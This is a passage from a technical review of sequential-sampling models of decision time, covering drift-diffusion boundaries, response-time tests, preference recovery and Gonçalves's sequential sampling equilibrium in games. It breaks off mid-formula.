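Still, the low figure weakens the test, because comparing the two averages is the only check here that doesn't depend on the fitted model. With so few errors, the estimate of h probably depends mostly on the shape of each person's distribution of times. To infer a boundary from that shape, one must assume that evidence follows a Brownian motion and that the drift equals the difference in ratings.

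Another difficulty is that the fits had three free parameters, α, g and h, but none for non-decision time, which is the time it takes to see the foods and press a key. In such a fit, someone who can't respond in the first 0.3 seconds looks like someone whose boundary starts very high and then drops. I expect this to bias the estimates towards a falling boundary, though it is hard to say by how much.

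Even a significant difference in all 39 people would not have ruled out a constant boundary, because each person's average mixes easy and hard choices, and mixing them is enough to make errors slow.

### Dots that pay

In *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, Bhui (2019) designed an experiment to match the assumptions of the uncertain-difference model. On each trial, the participant watched 100 dots. Some moved steadily left, some steadily right, and the rest at random. The participant picked a direction and earned 2 cents for every ten dots moving steadily that way in the first block of 100 trials, and 4 cents in the second. With 30 dots moving left and 20 moving right, choosing left earned 6 cents in the first block and choosing right earned 4.

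The strength of the signal and the amount at stake therefore rose and fell together, as the model requires. Bhui drew the two numbers of dots independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 7, and told the participants, all Caltech students, about this distribution, which makes it more plausible that they had the right prior. The stakes were low. By my calculation from these figures, the better direction was worth an average of 1.6 cents more in the first block and 3.2 cents more in the second.

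Bhui had usable data from 23 people. In the first block, they chose the better direction 63.6% of the time and took 4.27 seconds on average. In the second, they chose it 68.2% of the time and took 3.69 seconds on average. They had both higher pay and more practice in the second block, so we can't tell which caused the improvement.

Bhui then compared a constant boundary, the approximately optimal boundary, and a boundary of the form 1/(g + ht) with g and h both free. The approximately optimal boundary had no more free parameters than the constant one, because the experiment fixed σ₀ at 7 and the cost of time replaced b. It is also easier to falsify than the free form because it requires h/g to equal σ₀²/α², so the noise in a person's evidence determines how quickly the boundary falls relative to its starting height.

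Bhui compared the boundaries using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The approximately optimal boundary had the best BIC for 16 people, the free-form boundary for 5 and the constant boundary for 2.

Accuracy also fell by about one percentage point with each extra second of response time, holding the difference in dots constant. One response in twenty took more than ten seconds, long enough for the drop to become substantial. With that control, a mix of easy and hard trials can't explain the decline, although it could in the snack data.

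All three models reproduced the average times and accuracy well, but they differed on the slowest responses. When the two numbers of dots were close, people made fewer extremely long decisions than a constant boundary predicts.

Drift may vary between trials with the same dots, for example because attention wanders. Bhui left out a model that combines this variation with a constant boundary because extra parameters make falling boundaries hard to identify. Such a model would also produce slow errors. It is less clear that it could explain the missing long responses, since drift would be very weak on some trials, and a constant boundary makes those trials slow.

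A better fit doesn't show that people stop at exactly the right time. Bhui discusses an experiment by Oud and colleagues (2016) in which people chose the larger of two sets of twinkling dots. They earned more when the experimenters gave each of them a personal deadline, which contained no new information about the dots, so they had apparently been spending too long on some choices. The gain was 15 cents on average earnings of $18.29, and Bhui takes this to mean that theories of optimal stopping can still predict behaviour well. I think that's right, but such a small gain also means that people in these experiments have very little reason to get the boundary right.

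### Testing the model with any boundary

Comparing a few boundaries shows which fits best, but all of them could be wrong. In *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020) derive a test that allows for any boundary.

Suppose a person makes the same choice many times, and let p(t) be the probability that she picks her more frequent choice when she decides at time t. Define the imbalance of her choices at that time as

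I(t) = (2p(t) − 1) · ln(p(t)/(1 − p(t))).

This is zero if she is equally likely to choose either option, and it grows as her choices become more one-sided. In a DDM with α = 1, the log odds at time t equal δb(t), and the average evidence at stopping equals δ times the mean decision time. Combining the two gives

δ = √(average imbalance / mean decision time) and b(t) = ln(p(t)/(1 − p(t)))/δ.

(The paper scales the noise differently, which adds a factor of 2 to both formulas.)

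If she picks the same option 88% of the time, however long she takes, and her mean decision time is 1.52, the average imbalance is also 1.52, so δ is 1 and the boundary is constant at 2. The model then has no free parameters left, so it determines the entire distribution of her decision times, including its standard deviation of 1.17. If her times were all close to 1.52, no DDM could describe her behavior. The test therefore simulates decision times from the recovered drift and boundary and compares them with her actual times.

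For choices between goods, the boundary must also be the same for every pair, and the drifts must add up. If the drift is 0.5 for an apple over crisps and 0.3 for crisps over raisins, it must be 0.8 for the apple over raisins.

Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues try the test only on artificial data. They generate 1,000 choices at a time from a DDM with a constant boundary, so a test at the 5% level should reject the model 5% of the time. It rejects 4.8% of the time when they assume a constant boundary in the estimation, but 8% to 11% of the time with the most flexible estimate they try. A flexible estimate also makes a wrong model harder to detect. When the artificial decisions arrive at random at a constant rate, the test rejects the DDM every time if they assume a constant boundary, but only 28% of the time with the most flexible estimate.

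The snack data can't support such a test, because no pair of foods could appear more than six times. Some perceptual experiments come closer to allowing one. *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time*, a paper on recovering boundaries from data, uses the brightness judgements collected by Ratcliff and Rouder, whose three subjects each completed about 8,000 trials over 11 days. A person's appetite would probably change over 8,000 choices between the same two snacks.

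### Evidence for constant boundaries

In *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015), Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues compared constant and falling boundaries using data from humans and monkeys in three kinds of task. They report that the evidence favoured constant boundaries overall, though the answer may depend on the procedure, including how much practice the subjects had. In *Comparing fixed and collapsing boundary versions of the diffusion model* (2016), Voskuilen, Ratcliff and Smith studied only humans. The constant boundary did better by BIC in all six of their experiments, four on judging numbers of items and two on judging the direction of motion.

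These results count against the idea that boundaries generally fall. They are weaker evidence against the uncertain-difference model, which concerns choices where a weak signal also means a small loss from choosing wrongly. In an ordinary perceptual task, the penalty for an error can be the same on hard and easy trials. A person who is unsure how hard the trial is should still lower her boundary over time, but more slowly than if the stakes also shrank with the signal. Bhui leaves open how much difference the payment makes in practice. An experimenter could test this by showing the same people the same dots, with a fixed reward for a correct answer in one condition and a proportional reward in the other.

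Recent studies have found falling boundaries in tasks with deadlines. In *Transcutaneous vagus nerve stimulation boosts evidence accumulation during perceptual decision making*, participants had 2.5 seconds to respond, and a linearly falling boundary fitted better than a constant one. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of research on decisions in traffic, describes a similar result for pedestrians with a shrinking window in which to cross. The review also covers comparisons in which constant boundaries do about as well, and concludes that the usefulness of falling ones depends on the task and the rest of the model. Even someone who knows the size of the difference has a reason to lower her boundary when there is a deadline, so these studies do little to support the uncertain-difference model in particular.

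Choosing the wrong boundary can also lead researchers to misinterpret the rest of the model. In *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026) reanalyse an experiment by Vassena and colleagues in which 22 people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two bundles of symbols worth known amounts of money. Vassena and colleagues had used boundaries that stayed constant within a trial, and found lower ones on hard trials. They concluded that people deliberately require less evidence when a choice is hard, so that they answer in time.

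But their model predicted a distribution of times with a much longer tail than the real one. Ritz and colleagues show that a boundary that falls during each trial can help explain the apparent adjustment. Hard trials tend to last longer and so end when the boundary is lower. Fitting a model with constant boundaries can then wrongly suggest that the boundary was lower from the start. Another model, in which two competing totals inhibit each other, also accounted for the behaviour without any deliberate adjustment to difficulty.

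Ritz and colleagues also checked their method on artificial data. The method tended to favour falling boundaries even when they had generated the data with constant ones, although this bias was about a tenth the size of the differences they found in the real data. More researchers should run this check, especially when the two models fit almost equally well.

### Predicting choices and recovering preferences

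Response times can be useful even while researchers still dispute the shape of the boundary. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* cites studies from 1951 to 2022 in which people took longest to choose when they were closest to indifferent. This supports time-revealed indifference for individual choices and suggests that a researcher can use speed to measure how strongly someone prefers one option.

Suppose a woman always picks chocolate over crackers and raisins over crackers. We can't tell from these choices whether she would pick chocolate or raisins. Suppose also that, after subtracting non-decision time, she takes 2 units of time to choose chocolate over crackers and 3.86 to choose raisins over crackers. In a simple DDM with b = 4 and α = 1, these times correspond to drifts of 2 and 1. The drift for chocolate over raisins is then 2 − 1 = 1, so she should pick chocolate 98% of the time.

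*Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times …* (Clithero, 2018) combines response times with a model of the decision process to improve predictions of new choices.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) gives a formula for the constant-boundary case. If we score one option as +1 and the other as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals δ/b. Someone who picks the +1 option 88% of the time and takes 1.52 units of time on average has an average choice of 0.76, so δ/b is 0.5. Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, in *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, likewise estimate utilities and boundaries directly from the experimental data, so people don't need to rate the options separately.

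All of these calculations depend on the DDM. In *Time Will Tell* (2021), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer ask what we can learn from response times under weaker assumptions. In their model, as Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues describe it, a person's utilities vary randomly from one occasion to the next, and her response time depends only on her utilities at that moment. To recover her underlying preference, we must assume that the random part of the difference in utility averages zero and that a larger difference at the moment of choice always produces a faster response.

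A person can choose one option more often and still value the other more on average. Suppose a man picks tea over coffee on 60% of mornings. If tea is worth 1 more to him than coffee on those mornings, and coffee is worth 3 more than tea on the others, then coffee is better for him by 0.6 on average (0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1). His response times would give us reason to suspect this, because he would choose coffee quickly and tea slowly.

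We can infer that he likes tea at least as much as coffee if, by every point in time, he is at least as likely to have chosen tea as coffee. This is because a tea choice by time t means tea is ahead by at least some amount, and a coffee choice by time t means coffee is ahead by at least the same amount. If tea is more likely than coffee to be ahead by every such amount, it must also be ahead on average. In the example, his fastest choices are all for coffee, so the condition fails and we can't conclude that he prefers tea.

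We can infer the wrong preference if the random part doesn't average zero. In a DDM, for example, coffee might be slightly better, with a drift of 0.2 towards it and boundaries at 2, but the man starts halfway towards tea out of habit. He picks tea 67% of the time, and many of those choices come early. The condition holds, so we would wrongly infer that he prefers tea. If he merely favours whatever is on the left, an experimenter can randomise the positions, but that doesn't remove a habit of choosing tea itself.

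### Why hard problems can be quick

Researchers also use response times to measure how difficult a problem is. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* considers a person who knows from the start how informative her evidence will be and stops gathering it at the optimal time. In this example, the right answer is worth 1 more than the wrong one, each unit of time reduces her payoff by 0.05, and she initially thinks both answers are equally likely. The paper's equations give the following results, where the signal-to-noise ratio is the drift divided by the standard deviation of the noise per unit of time.

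| Signal-to-noise ratio | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 97% | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 2.72 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.25 |

Accuracy falls steadily as the problem gets harder, but decision time is longest at a ratio of 0.5. Someone who saw only the times would rank the problem with a ratio of 0.1 as the easiest of the five. An average time of about 1.5 could come from someone who is nearly always right or someone who is wrong a third of the time.

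This result depends on the decision-maker recognising the difficulty in advance. If she used the same boundary for every problem, the hardest would always take longest. In the uncertain-difference model, she learns how close the options are only by thinking about them. Real problems probably fall between these cases. A person can often see that a tax form will be hard before reading it, but may not realise that two flats are almost equally good until she has compared them for an hour.

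In a version of the model where people also choose how hard to concentrate, those with higher ability, meaning those who find it easier to concentrate, are always more accurate. They are faster than others on easy problems but slower on sufficiently hard ones, because they keep working where others give up. Slow answers could therefore indicate high or low ability, depending on the problem.

The paper proposes measuring difficulty by changing the incentives slightly. If a researcher adds one cent to the payoff from one option in each of two problems, choices should shift more in the harder problem, where people are less sure which option is better. This works even if the researcher doesn't know the right answer, as when the options are insurance plans and people have different needs. However, the groups facing the two problems must have the same mix of preferences, and some people must still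 choose each option. The effect of one cent may also be too small to detect without a very large sample.

### From choosing alone to reasoning about others

Experiments on individual choice can show how long people keep looking for evidence, and whether they respond to stakes and deadlines. They reveal less about the mental process during that time. Bhui points to proofs that for any diffusion model with symmetric boundaries, there is a model with two independent totals, one for each option, that produces exactly the same choices and response times. So even if a diffusion model fit the data perfectly, that would not show that people keep a single running total, let alone what they put into it.

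Bhui's participants also had advantages that a player in an unfamiliar game would lack. They knew the distribution of the dots, could see the dots the whole time, and learned the true numbers after each of 200 trials.

An experimenter could get a little closer to strategic reasoning by having people play the same game against a person and against a computer. In the earlier example, Ann wants to meet Ben but doesn't know whether he will go to the café or the park. If she instead plays against a computer that she knows picks the café three times in ten, the café is worth 1.2 to her on average and the park 0.7. She is then in effect choosing alone, although she still has to read the payoffs and compare the averages. If she takes four seconds against the computer and nine against Ben, the extra five seconds are presumably related to Ben, but we couldn't learn how she spent them by fitting a model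 to her choices between snacks.

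## Equilibrium theory: players who sample one another's behaviour

Ann may have spent her extra five seconds remembering what people like Ben usually do. Gonçalves builds an equilibrium theory on this idea. Each player treats the opponent's behaviour as an unknown frequency, looks at examples of it, and acts once another example is no longer worth the effort. The opponent does the same, so each player samples behaviour that results from sampling.

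Gonçalves presented an early version of the theory in *Sequential Sampling and Equilibrium* (2020) and has revised it several times since. The latest version, now called *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium*, dates from November 2023. Gonçalves's page on RePEc, an online index of economics research, lists it as a working paper.

### From a prior to an equilibrium

Suppose two players can each choose a or b. One of them, the Matcher, wants to choose the same action as her opponent, but she doesn't know q, the frequency with which people in the opponent's role choose a. She starts with a prior probability distribution over q and can then sample the choices of people in that role. Each draw costs c and shows an a with probability q, independently of the other draws. After each draw, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and decides whether to draw again.

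Let v be the expected payoff of whichever action looks better to her now, and let V be her expected payoff, net of further costs, if she samples optimally from now on. Then

V(beliefs) = max{ v(beliefs), E[V(beliefs after one more draw)] − c }.

She stops as soon as V equals v, and takes the action that looks better.

Her draws come from the true q, while her prior determines when she stops. Adding up the probabilities of all the sequences of draws that end with her choosing a gives p, the frequency with which Matchers choose a, as a function of q. The same calculation for the opponent gives q as a function of p. A sequential sampling equilibrium is a pair of frequencies that satisfies both functions.

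Choices in such an equilibrium look random to an observer, although every player takes the best action given her beliefs. Two Matchers with the same prior can act differently because they drew different examples. In quantal response equilibrium, by contrast, the randomness comes from mistakes. Gonçalves assumes that the Matcher learns about her opponent only from the draws, so she doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs or even whether the opponent is rational.

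### When to stop looking

Suppose the Matcher earns 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. Her prior for q is uniform between 0 and 1. After seeing k a's in n draws, she expects the next person to choose a with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). The table shows her expected gain from exactly one more draw, before subtracting the cost of that draw.

| Draws so far | Expected frequency of a | Expected payoff if she stops | Gain from exactly one more draw |
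|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| a | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| a, a | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| a, b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/10 |

The first draw is worth 1/6, or about 0.167, because it raises her chance of matching from 1/2 to 2/3. After drawing an a, she would gain nothing from a second draw alone, because another a would confirm her choice and a b would leave her indifferent.

But she could plan further ahead by taking a second draw, stopping if it is another a, and taking a third if it is a b. She needs the third draw with probability 1/3, and it is then worth 1/10, so the plan gains 1/30. It takes 4/3 draws on average, so it is worthwhile only if 4c/3 < 1/30, or c < 0.025. For any c between 0.025 and 0.167, she therefore draws exactly once and copies what she saw.

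A myopic player would consider only the next draw, and stop whenever that draw alone is not worth its cost. In this example she would stop after one draw even if c were a millionth. An optimal player with such a low cost would take many more, because she would recognise that the second draw could make a third one useful. Gonçalves assumes optimal stopping. (Alaoui and Penta derive a closely related model with myopic stopping from axioms about reasoning.)

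### Matching pennies

Now suppose the opponent is a Clasher, who earns 1 if the actions differ and nothing if they match. This game is matching pennies. He also has a uniform prior, and c is 0.1 for both players. Each draws once. The Matcher copies what she saw, so p = q. The Clasher does the opposite, so q = 1 − p. The only solution is p = q = 1/2, so each player chooses action a with probability 1/2, as in the Nash equilibrium.

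Suppose we raise the Matcher's payoff for matching on a to 4 and change nothing else. Before sampling, she expects to earn 2 from a and 0.5 from b. Action b is better only if q is below 20%, which her prior makes unlikely. Even if she could learn q exactly, her expected payoff would rise only from 2 to 2.1. A single draw costs 0.1 and would give her much less information than knowing q, so she chooses a without sampling. Every Clasher then draws an a and answers with b.

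This is far from the Nash equilibrium, in which the Matcher must still choose *a* with probability 0.5 to keep the Clasher indifferent, and the Clasher chooses *a* with probability 0.2 to keep the Matcher indifferent. The Matcher expects to earn 2 but always earns nothing, when she could earn 1 by choosing *b*.

With c = 0.1, the example exaggerates the effect of the payoff, because the Matcher goes straight from one draw to none. She starts sampling again if c falls below about 0.022. At c = 0.021, we can still write both players' rules down. The Clasher draws until he has seen the same action twice, which takes two or three draws, and chooses the opposite. The frequency with which he chooses a is therefore

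q = 1 − 3p² + 2p³.

The Matcher needs much more evidence for b than for a. If she sees an a in any of her first five draws, she stops and chooses a. If she draws six b's in a row, she chooses b. If the first a comes on the sixth draw, she continues, and chooses b only if the next five draws are all b's. This gives

p = 1 − (1 − q)⁶ − q(1 − q)¹⁰.

Solving the two equations gives the third row of the table.

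| | Matcher chooses a | Clasher chooses a |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs, c = 0.1 or 0.021 | 50% | 50% |
| Matcher's payoff 4, c = 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Matcher's payoff 4, c = 0.021 | 71% | 20% |
| Matcher's payoff 4, Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |

The Clasher now plays almost exactly as Nash equilibrium predicts. The Matcher is still 21 percentage points away from her equilibrium play, even though a draw costs only about half a percent of her largest prize.

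These results depend on the uniform prior. A Matcher who started out thinking that q was probably close to 20% would have much more reason to sample. The theory takes priors as given, so a researcher has some freedom to choose priors that fit the data. One could limit this freedom by requiring priors to be right on average, but Gonçalves points out that play would still differ from Nash equilibrium as long as players remained uncertain.

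### Why the prior must rule nothing out

With some priors, a player never stops sampling and no equilibrium exists. In an example from Gonçalves, the opponent can choose left, middle or right, and always chooses middle because it is the best action in every case. The player earns 1 for choosing up if the opponent chooses left, 1 for choosing down if the opponent chooses right, and nothing otherwise.

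Suppose the player is sure that the opponent's frequencies are either 70% left, 20% middle and 10% right, or the same with left and right swapped, and considers the two equally likely. She expects to earn 0.4 if she stops now and 0.58 after one draw, so she draws if c is below 0.18. If the draw shows middle, she learns nothing, because middle is equally likely under both possibilities, and the next draw is worth as much to her as the first. If every draw shows middle, she goes on drawing forever.

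Under her beliefs, this is nearly impossible, since she puts the chance of even ten middles in a row at about one in ten million. But her prior rules out the truth, so she cannot learn it from any amount of evidence.

Gonçalves avoids the problem by requiring a prior with full support, which gives some probability to every neighbourhood of every possible set of frequencies. Beliefs then settle around the observed frequencies at a speed that depends on the number of draws, not on their results. After enough draws, one more can hardly change the player's beliefs, so it can't be worth c. There is therefore a maximum number of draws she will take, whatever her opponent does.

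This maximum also helps prove that an equilibrium exists. With a limited number of draws, each player's choice frequencies are finite sums of products of the opponents' frequencies, like the formulas for the Matcher and the Clasher. These functions are continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one set of frequencies is consistent for every player.

A player who knew that q was either 30% or 70% would have no such maximum. Like the diner who knows the size of the difference, she would keep sampling for as long as the evidence stayed balanced.

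### Cheaper draws and more sophisticated play

In the altered version of Ann and Ben's game, Ann dislikes the park and always goes to the café. Ben earns 2 if he has the café to himself and 1 if he has the park to himself, so he should go to the park.

Suppose Ben has a uniform prior over how often people like Ann go to the café. He expects to earn 1 at the café and 0.5 at the park, so without sampling he goes to the café. If his first draw shows someone like Ann at the café, the two places look equally good. A second such draw makes the park better. Anticipating this, he starts drawing if c is below 1/18, or about 0.056. He then sees only people at the café and goes to the park every time. If c is higher, he goes to the café every time without drawing.

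Multiplying all of Ben's payoffs by three has the same effect on his behaviour as dividing his cost per draw by three. If a draw costs 0.1, he decides quickly at the original stakes and goes to the café. At triple stakes he takes longer to decide and goes to the park. To an observer, he would appear to have moved from level-1 to level-2 reasoning, even though he hasn't thought about Ann's reasons and might not know that she dislikes the park.

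Gonçalves proves a general version of this result. For any k, if the cost of a draw is low enough for every player, equilibrium play includes only k-rationalizable actions. The proof works up from k = 1:

- Nobody ever chooses an action that is not a best response to some belief, so all play is 1-rationalizable whatever the cost.
- If everyone's opponents use only (k − 1)-rationalizable actions, all the draws show such actions. After enough draws, a player's beliefs put nearly all their weight on them, and her best response is then k-rationalizable.
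- If c is low enough, every player who needs evidence takes at least that many draws.

How low the cost must be depends on the prior. If Ben started as if he had already seen ten people like Ann at the park, he would have to see 22 at the café before he preferred the park. The theorem explains how higher stakes can change behaviour, which is impossible if players take a fixed number of draws whatever the stakes. It does not imply that every small increase in stakes makes play more sophisticated.

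### Why a higher payoff makes an action more frequent and faster

The own-payoff effect follows from how a player samples. Suppose we hold the Clasher's behaviour constant and raise the Matcher's payoff to a.

If she would already have stopped and chosen a at her current beliefs, she still does. The increase in a's payoff raises the value of choosing a now by its full expected amount, and raises the value of continuing by no more than that, since she might end up choosing b. If she would not have stopped and chosen b, she still doesn't, because the value of b is unchanged and the value of continuing hasn't fallen. So whatever she draws, she chooses a no later than before and b no sooner. Gonçalves proves this for any number of actions.

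In equilibrium, raising the Matcher's payoff to a never makes her choose a less often, even though the Clasher also responds. The more often she chooses a, the more a's he draws and the more often he chooses b. If she chose a less often after the increase, he would draw fewer a's and choose a more often. She would then draw more a's and also earn more from matching on them, so she would choose a at least as often as before, which is a contradiction. Quantal response equilibrium also produces the own-payoff effect, but by assuming that people choose an action more often when it pays more.

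The argument also implies that the Clasher, because he draws more a's, should choose b more often and sooner. At c = 0.021, raising the Matcher's payoff from 1 to 4 increases the chance that he has chosen b within two draws from 25% to 51%, and the chance that he ever chooses b from 50% to 80%. The chance that he has chosen a within two draws falls from 25% to 8%. Gonçalves reports the same pattern in decision times from a matching-pennies experiment.

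The theory makes no such prediction about the Matcher's own average speed. The higher payoff makes her quicker to settle on a, but the Clasher now plays a less often, so she sees fewer a's. The net effect depends on c, the cost of a draw. At c = 0.1 she goes from one draw to none, whereas at c = 0.021 her average rises from 2.5 draws to 3.9. If Matchers in an experiment slowed down when their payoff rose, this could therefore be evidence against the theory only if the experimenter knew the cost of a draw.

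In a two-player game with two actions each, a player who has sampled at all always chooses the best response to her last draw. If the last draw had left her choice unchanged, the opposite draw must have been able to change it. But a draw that supports her current choice would have made stopping look even better, and she had already decided that stopping wasn't good enough. The Matcher's rule at c = 0.021 is an example, since she stops on an a when she chooses a and on a b when she chooses b. An experimenter could check this directly by letting people pay to look up past choices.

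Suppose, for example, that the Matcher stopped after drawing a b and still chose a. Had she drawn an a instead, she would have been surer of a, so she would also have stopped and chosen a. The draw could not have changed her action, so she would have stopped sampling before that draw.

### How the boundaries collapse

The sharpest results about time require the prior to be a Beta distribution. Such a prior acts like a set of imaginary past draws. The uniform prior, for instance, is equivalent to having already seen one a and one b. Let n be the total number of draws, imaginary and real, and let x be the frequency of a that would make the player indifferent between her two actions.

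Gonçalves proves that she continues only while her estimate of q lies inside a band around x, and that this band narrows as n grows. It closes completely when even an indifferent player would not pay for one more draw. If S is what she loses by choosing wrongly when the opponent plays a, plus what she loses by choosing wrongly when the opponent plays b, one more draw gains an indifferent player S·x(1 − x)/(n + 1). The band therefore closes at

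n = S·x(1 − x)/c − 1.

In matching pennies with equal payoffs, S is 2 and x is 1/2. At c = 0.1 the band closes at n = 4, and at c = 0.01 it closes at n = 49, so a player with a uniform prior never takes more than 47 draws. The formula also helps explain why the Matcher with a payoff of 4 doesn't sample at c = 0.1. Her band stays open until n = 7, but it surrounds 20% and excludes her initial estimate of 50%.

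This boundary collapses for the same reason as in the uncertain-difference model. The diner's threshold approaches zero but never reaches it, because she can always think for a slightly shorter moment at a slightly lower cost. But the Matcher must bear the cost of a whole draw, so her boundaries meet after a finite time.

Time-revealed indifference follows from the narrowing band. At c = 0.021, a Clasher who stops after two draws estimates one action's frequency at 75%, while a Clasher who needs three draws puts it at only 60%. The inference is about what the player believes when he stops, so it holds even if his prior is wrong, but it is weak evidence of how close the two actions really were. A slow Clasher may just have drawn an unrepresentative sample.

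### As draws become free

Gonçalves proves that as the cost of a draw goes to zero, sequential sampling equilibria can only approach Nash equilibria. A player decides when to stop based on what she has drawn, so her final sample is not an ordinary random sample. The proof therefore needs more than the obvious argument that when this cost is very low, players take many draws, learn the true frequencies, and best-respond to them.

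The Clasher's rule is biased at c = 0.021 when the Matcher chooses *a* half the time. After two draws, the frequency he has observed is wrong by 25 percentage points on average. By the time he stops, the average error is 33 points, because he stops at once if the two draws agree and continues only if they differ, which is when his sample is exactly right.

Gonçalves's 2023 proof mistakenly assumes that the expected error cannot grow as a player keeps drawing, and in this example it does. The theorem still holds, because another argument can replace that step. As the minimum number of draws increases, the probability that the observed frequency is far from the truth at any point after that minimum is reached shrinks to zero, whatever the stopping rule. A player who needs evidence will make at least any given number of draws if the sampling cost is low enough. The 2020 version instead shows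 that optimal sampling drives expected regret to zero as the cost vanishes.

Some Nash equilibria can't arise in this way. Suppose two people each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone. But B is weakly dominated, meaning it never does better than A and sometimes does worse. A player whose prior rules nothing out thinks there is some chance that the other will choose A, so she chooses A herself, however small the sampling cost.

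Gonçalves shows that any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which no player uses a weakly dominated action is the limit for some priors. If each player's action also remains a best response after any small change in the others' behaviour, the equilibrium is a limit for every full-support prior.

The connection with Nash equilibrium depends on optimal stopping. Consider a myopic Matcher with a payoff of 4. If her first draw were a b, she would lower her estimate of q to 1/3, and a would still be worth 4/3 against 2/3 for b. One draw can't change her mind, so she never takes it, even if it costs almost nothing. She keeps choosing a, the Clasher keeps choosing b, and she keeps earning nothing. It is hard to believe people would continue like this when evidence was nearly free. But an optimal Matcher has to plan at least four draws ahead to see why the first is worthwhile, which seems a lot to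 ask of someone playing for a few dollars.

### Where do the draws come from?

Everything so far assumes that players can sample the behaviour that the equilibrium describes. This looks circular, because when the Matcher and the Clasher play for the first time, neither has any past behaviour for the other to sample.

Gonçalves considers a long series of populations. Each generation samples from the record of all earlier play, acts once, adds its choices to the record and leaves. Players don't know how old the record is and treat it as coming from a stable pattern of behaviour. If the frequencies in the record settle down, they settle at a sequential sampling equilibrium. Once they have settled, each new generation samples from the same frequencies and therefore acts in the same way. Since the record is an average of all the generations' choices, it can remain unchanged only if the new choices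 match it. Every sequential sampling equilibrium can arise through this process.

This process resembles fictitious play, an older model in which players best-respond to the whole record of past play, except that players now give up some utility to read the record. As in fictitious play, the frequencies may cycle forever, but they always converge if there are two players with two actions each and the game has only one Nash equilibrium.

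In other games, the starting point can matter a great deal. When both players want to match, payoffs are equal and c is 0.1, each player copies the single action she draws. Any frequency of a is then an equilibrium, as long as it is the same for both roles, so whatever mixture the first generation left can persist indefinitely.

The series of populations removes the circularity for newcomers to a game others have already played, but the difficulty remains when people face a new game. Gonçalves offers two interpretations of the draws that might help.

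One interpretation of sampling is that people look up data on how others behave. A seller can survey customers before setting a price, an occasional bidder can check how earlier auctions went, and a voter can look at how a party's representatives have voted. The assumption is quite natural in these cases, because the records exist and consulting them takes time. But the theory then describes research, which may take days, and explains little about a pause of a few seconds in a laboratory where nobody can look anything up.

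The other interpretation is that people sample their own memories of similar situations. This fits short pauses better, but similar situations can have different payoffs, and people behave differently in them. Gonçalves extends the theory to players who can't tell some situations apart. As the effort of each draw approaches zero, their play approaches Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium, in which people respond to others' average behaviour across the situations they can't distinguish.

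The averaging can have large effects. Suppose people play two versions of matching pennies equally often, and the Matcher earns 1 for matching on a in one version and 4 in the other. Everyone can see which version they are playing, but their memories mix the two. If the Clashers remembered a from more than half of all Matchers, they would choose b in both versions, and the Matchers would then also choose b, contradicting those memories. The reverse would happen if they remembered a from fewer than half, so the overall frequency must be exactly half. The Matchers therefore always choose a when it pays 4 and always choose b when it pays 1, whereas in Nash equilibrium they choose a half the time in each version. The own-payoff effect is as large as it can be, even though evidence is free. A researcher could easily mistake this behaviour for a sign that sampling was costly.

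Both interpretations also rely on behaviour being stationary, which Gonçalves acknowledges is a strong assumption. Suppose matching pennies has been played with equal payoffs for many generations, and the Matcher's payoff to *a* then rises to 4, with *c* at 0.1. The Matchers switch to *a* immediately. The Clashers learn about Matchers only from the record, where *a* still appears 50% of the time, so at first 50% of Clashers continue to choose *a*. After as many generations at the new payoff as at the old one, *a* makes up 75% of the record, and 25% of Clashers still choose *a*.

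A real Clasher who sees the new payoff table would probably react much sooner, because he can see that action a has become more attractive to the Matcher. To react on the first round, he has to reason from her payoffs, but in the basic theory those payoffs play no role in what he learns.

Gonçalves does allow the draws to represent stepwise reasoning more generally. The Clasher might then imagine one Matcher after another looking at the table and count how many choose a, which would let him respond to a game he has never played. But the equilibrium then requires his imagined Matchers to choose a exactly as often as real ones do, before he has seen any real ones. A record of past play is accurate because it consists of what people did, but nothing ensures that the play he imagines is accurate. If he underestimates how tempting a payoff of 4 is, more draws will make him more confident in the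 wrong frequency.

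## Other models of deliberation in games: linked accumulators, stepwise reasoning and fixed samples

Sequential sampling equilibrium requires the behaviour players imagine to match actual behaviour. Other models of deliberation drop that requirement, or keep it but fix the amount of sampling in advance. Many of these models predict similar choices, so they are easier to tell apart by their predictions of how long players take to decide.

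### Two linked accumulators

*The Dual Accumulator Model of Strategic Deliberation and Decision Making* (Golman, Bhatia and Kane, 2019) describes a player who imagines an action by her opponent and notes how well each of her own actions would do against it. She then imagines one of her own actions and notes how well each of her opponent's would do against it. She goes back and forth like this, keeping a running total for every action on both sides. The higher an action's total, the more often she imagines it.

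The model extends decision field theory, a 1993 theory in which a person choosing between gambles samples possible events with fixed probabilities. Fixed probabilities make sense for a coin toss because the outcome doesn't depend on how anyone bets. But an opponent may anticipate the player's choice, so in the new model the player's sampling probabilities shift as her own preferences develop.

Let Aᵢ be the total for her action i and Bⱼ the total for the opponent's action j. All totals start at zero. At step t she samples the opponent's action j with probability

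pⱼ = exp(λ(Bⱼ(t−1) + sⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(λ(Bₖ(t−1) + sₖ)),

and adds the payoff that each of her own actions would earn against it:

Aᵢ(t) = Aᵢ(t−1) + u(i, j).

She then samples one of her own actions, i, with probability

qᵢ = exp(λ(Aᵢ(t) + sᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(λ(Aₖ(t) + sₖ)),

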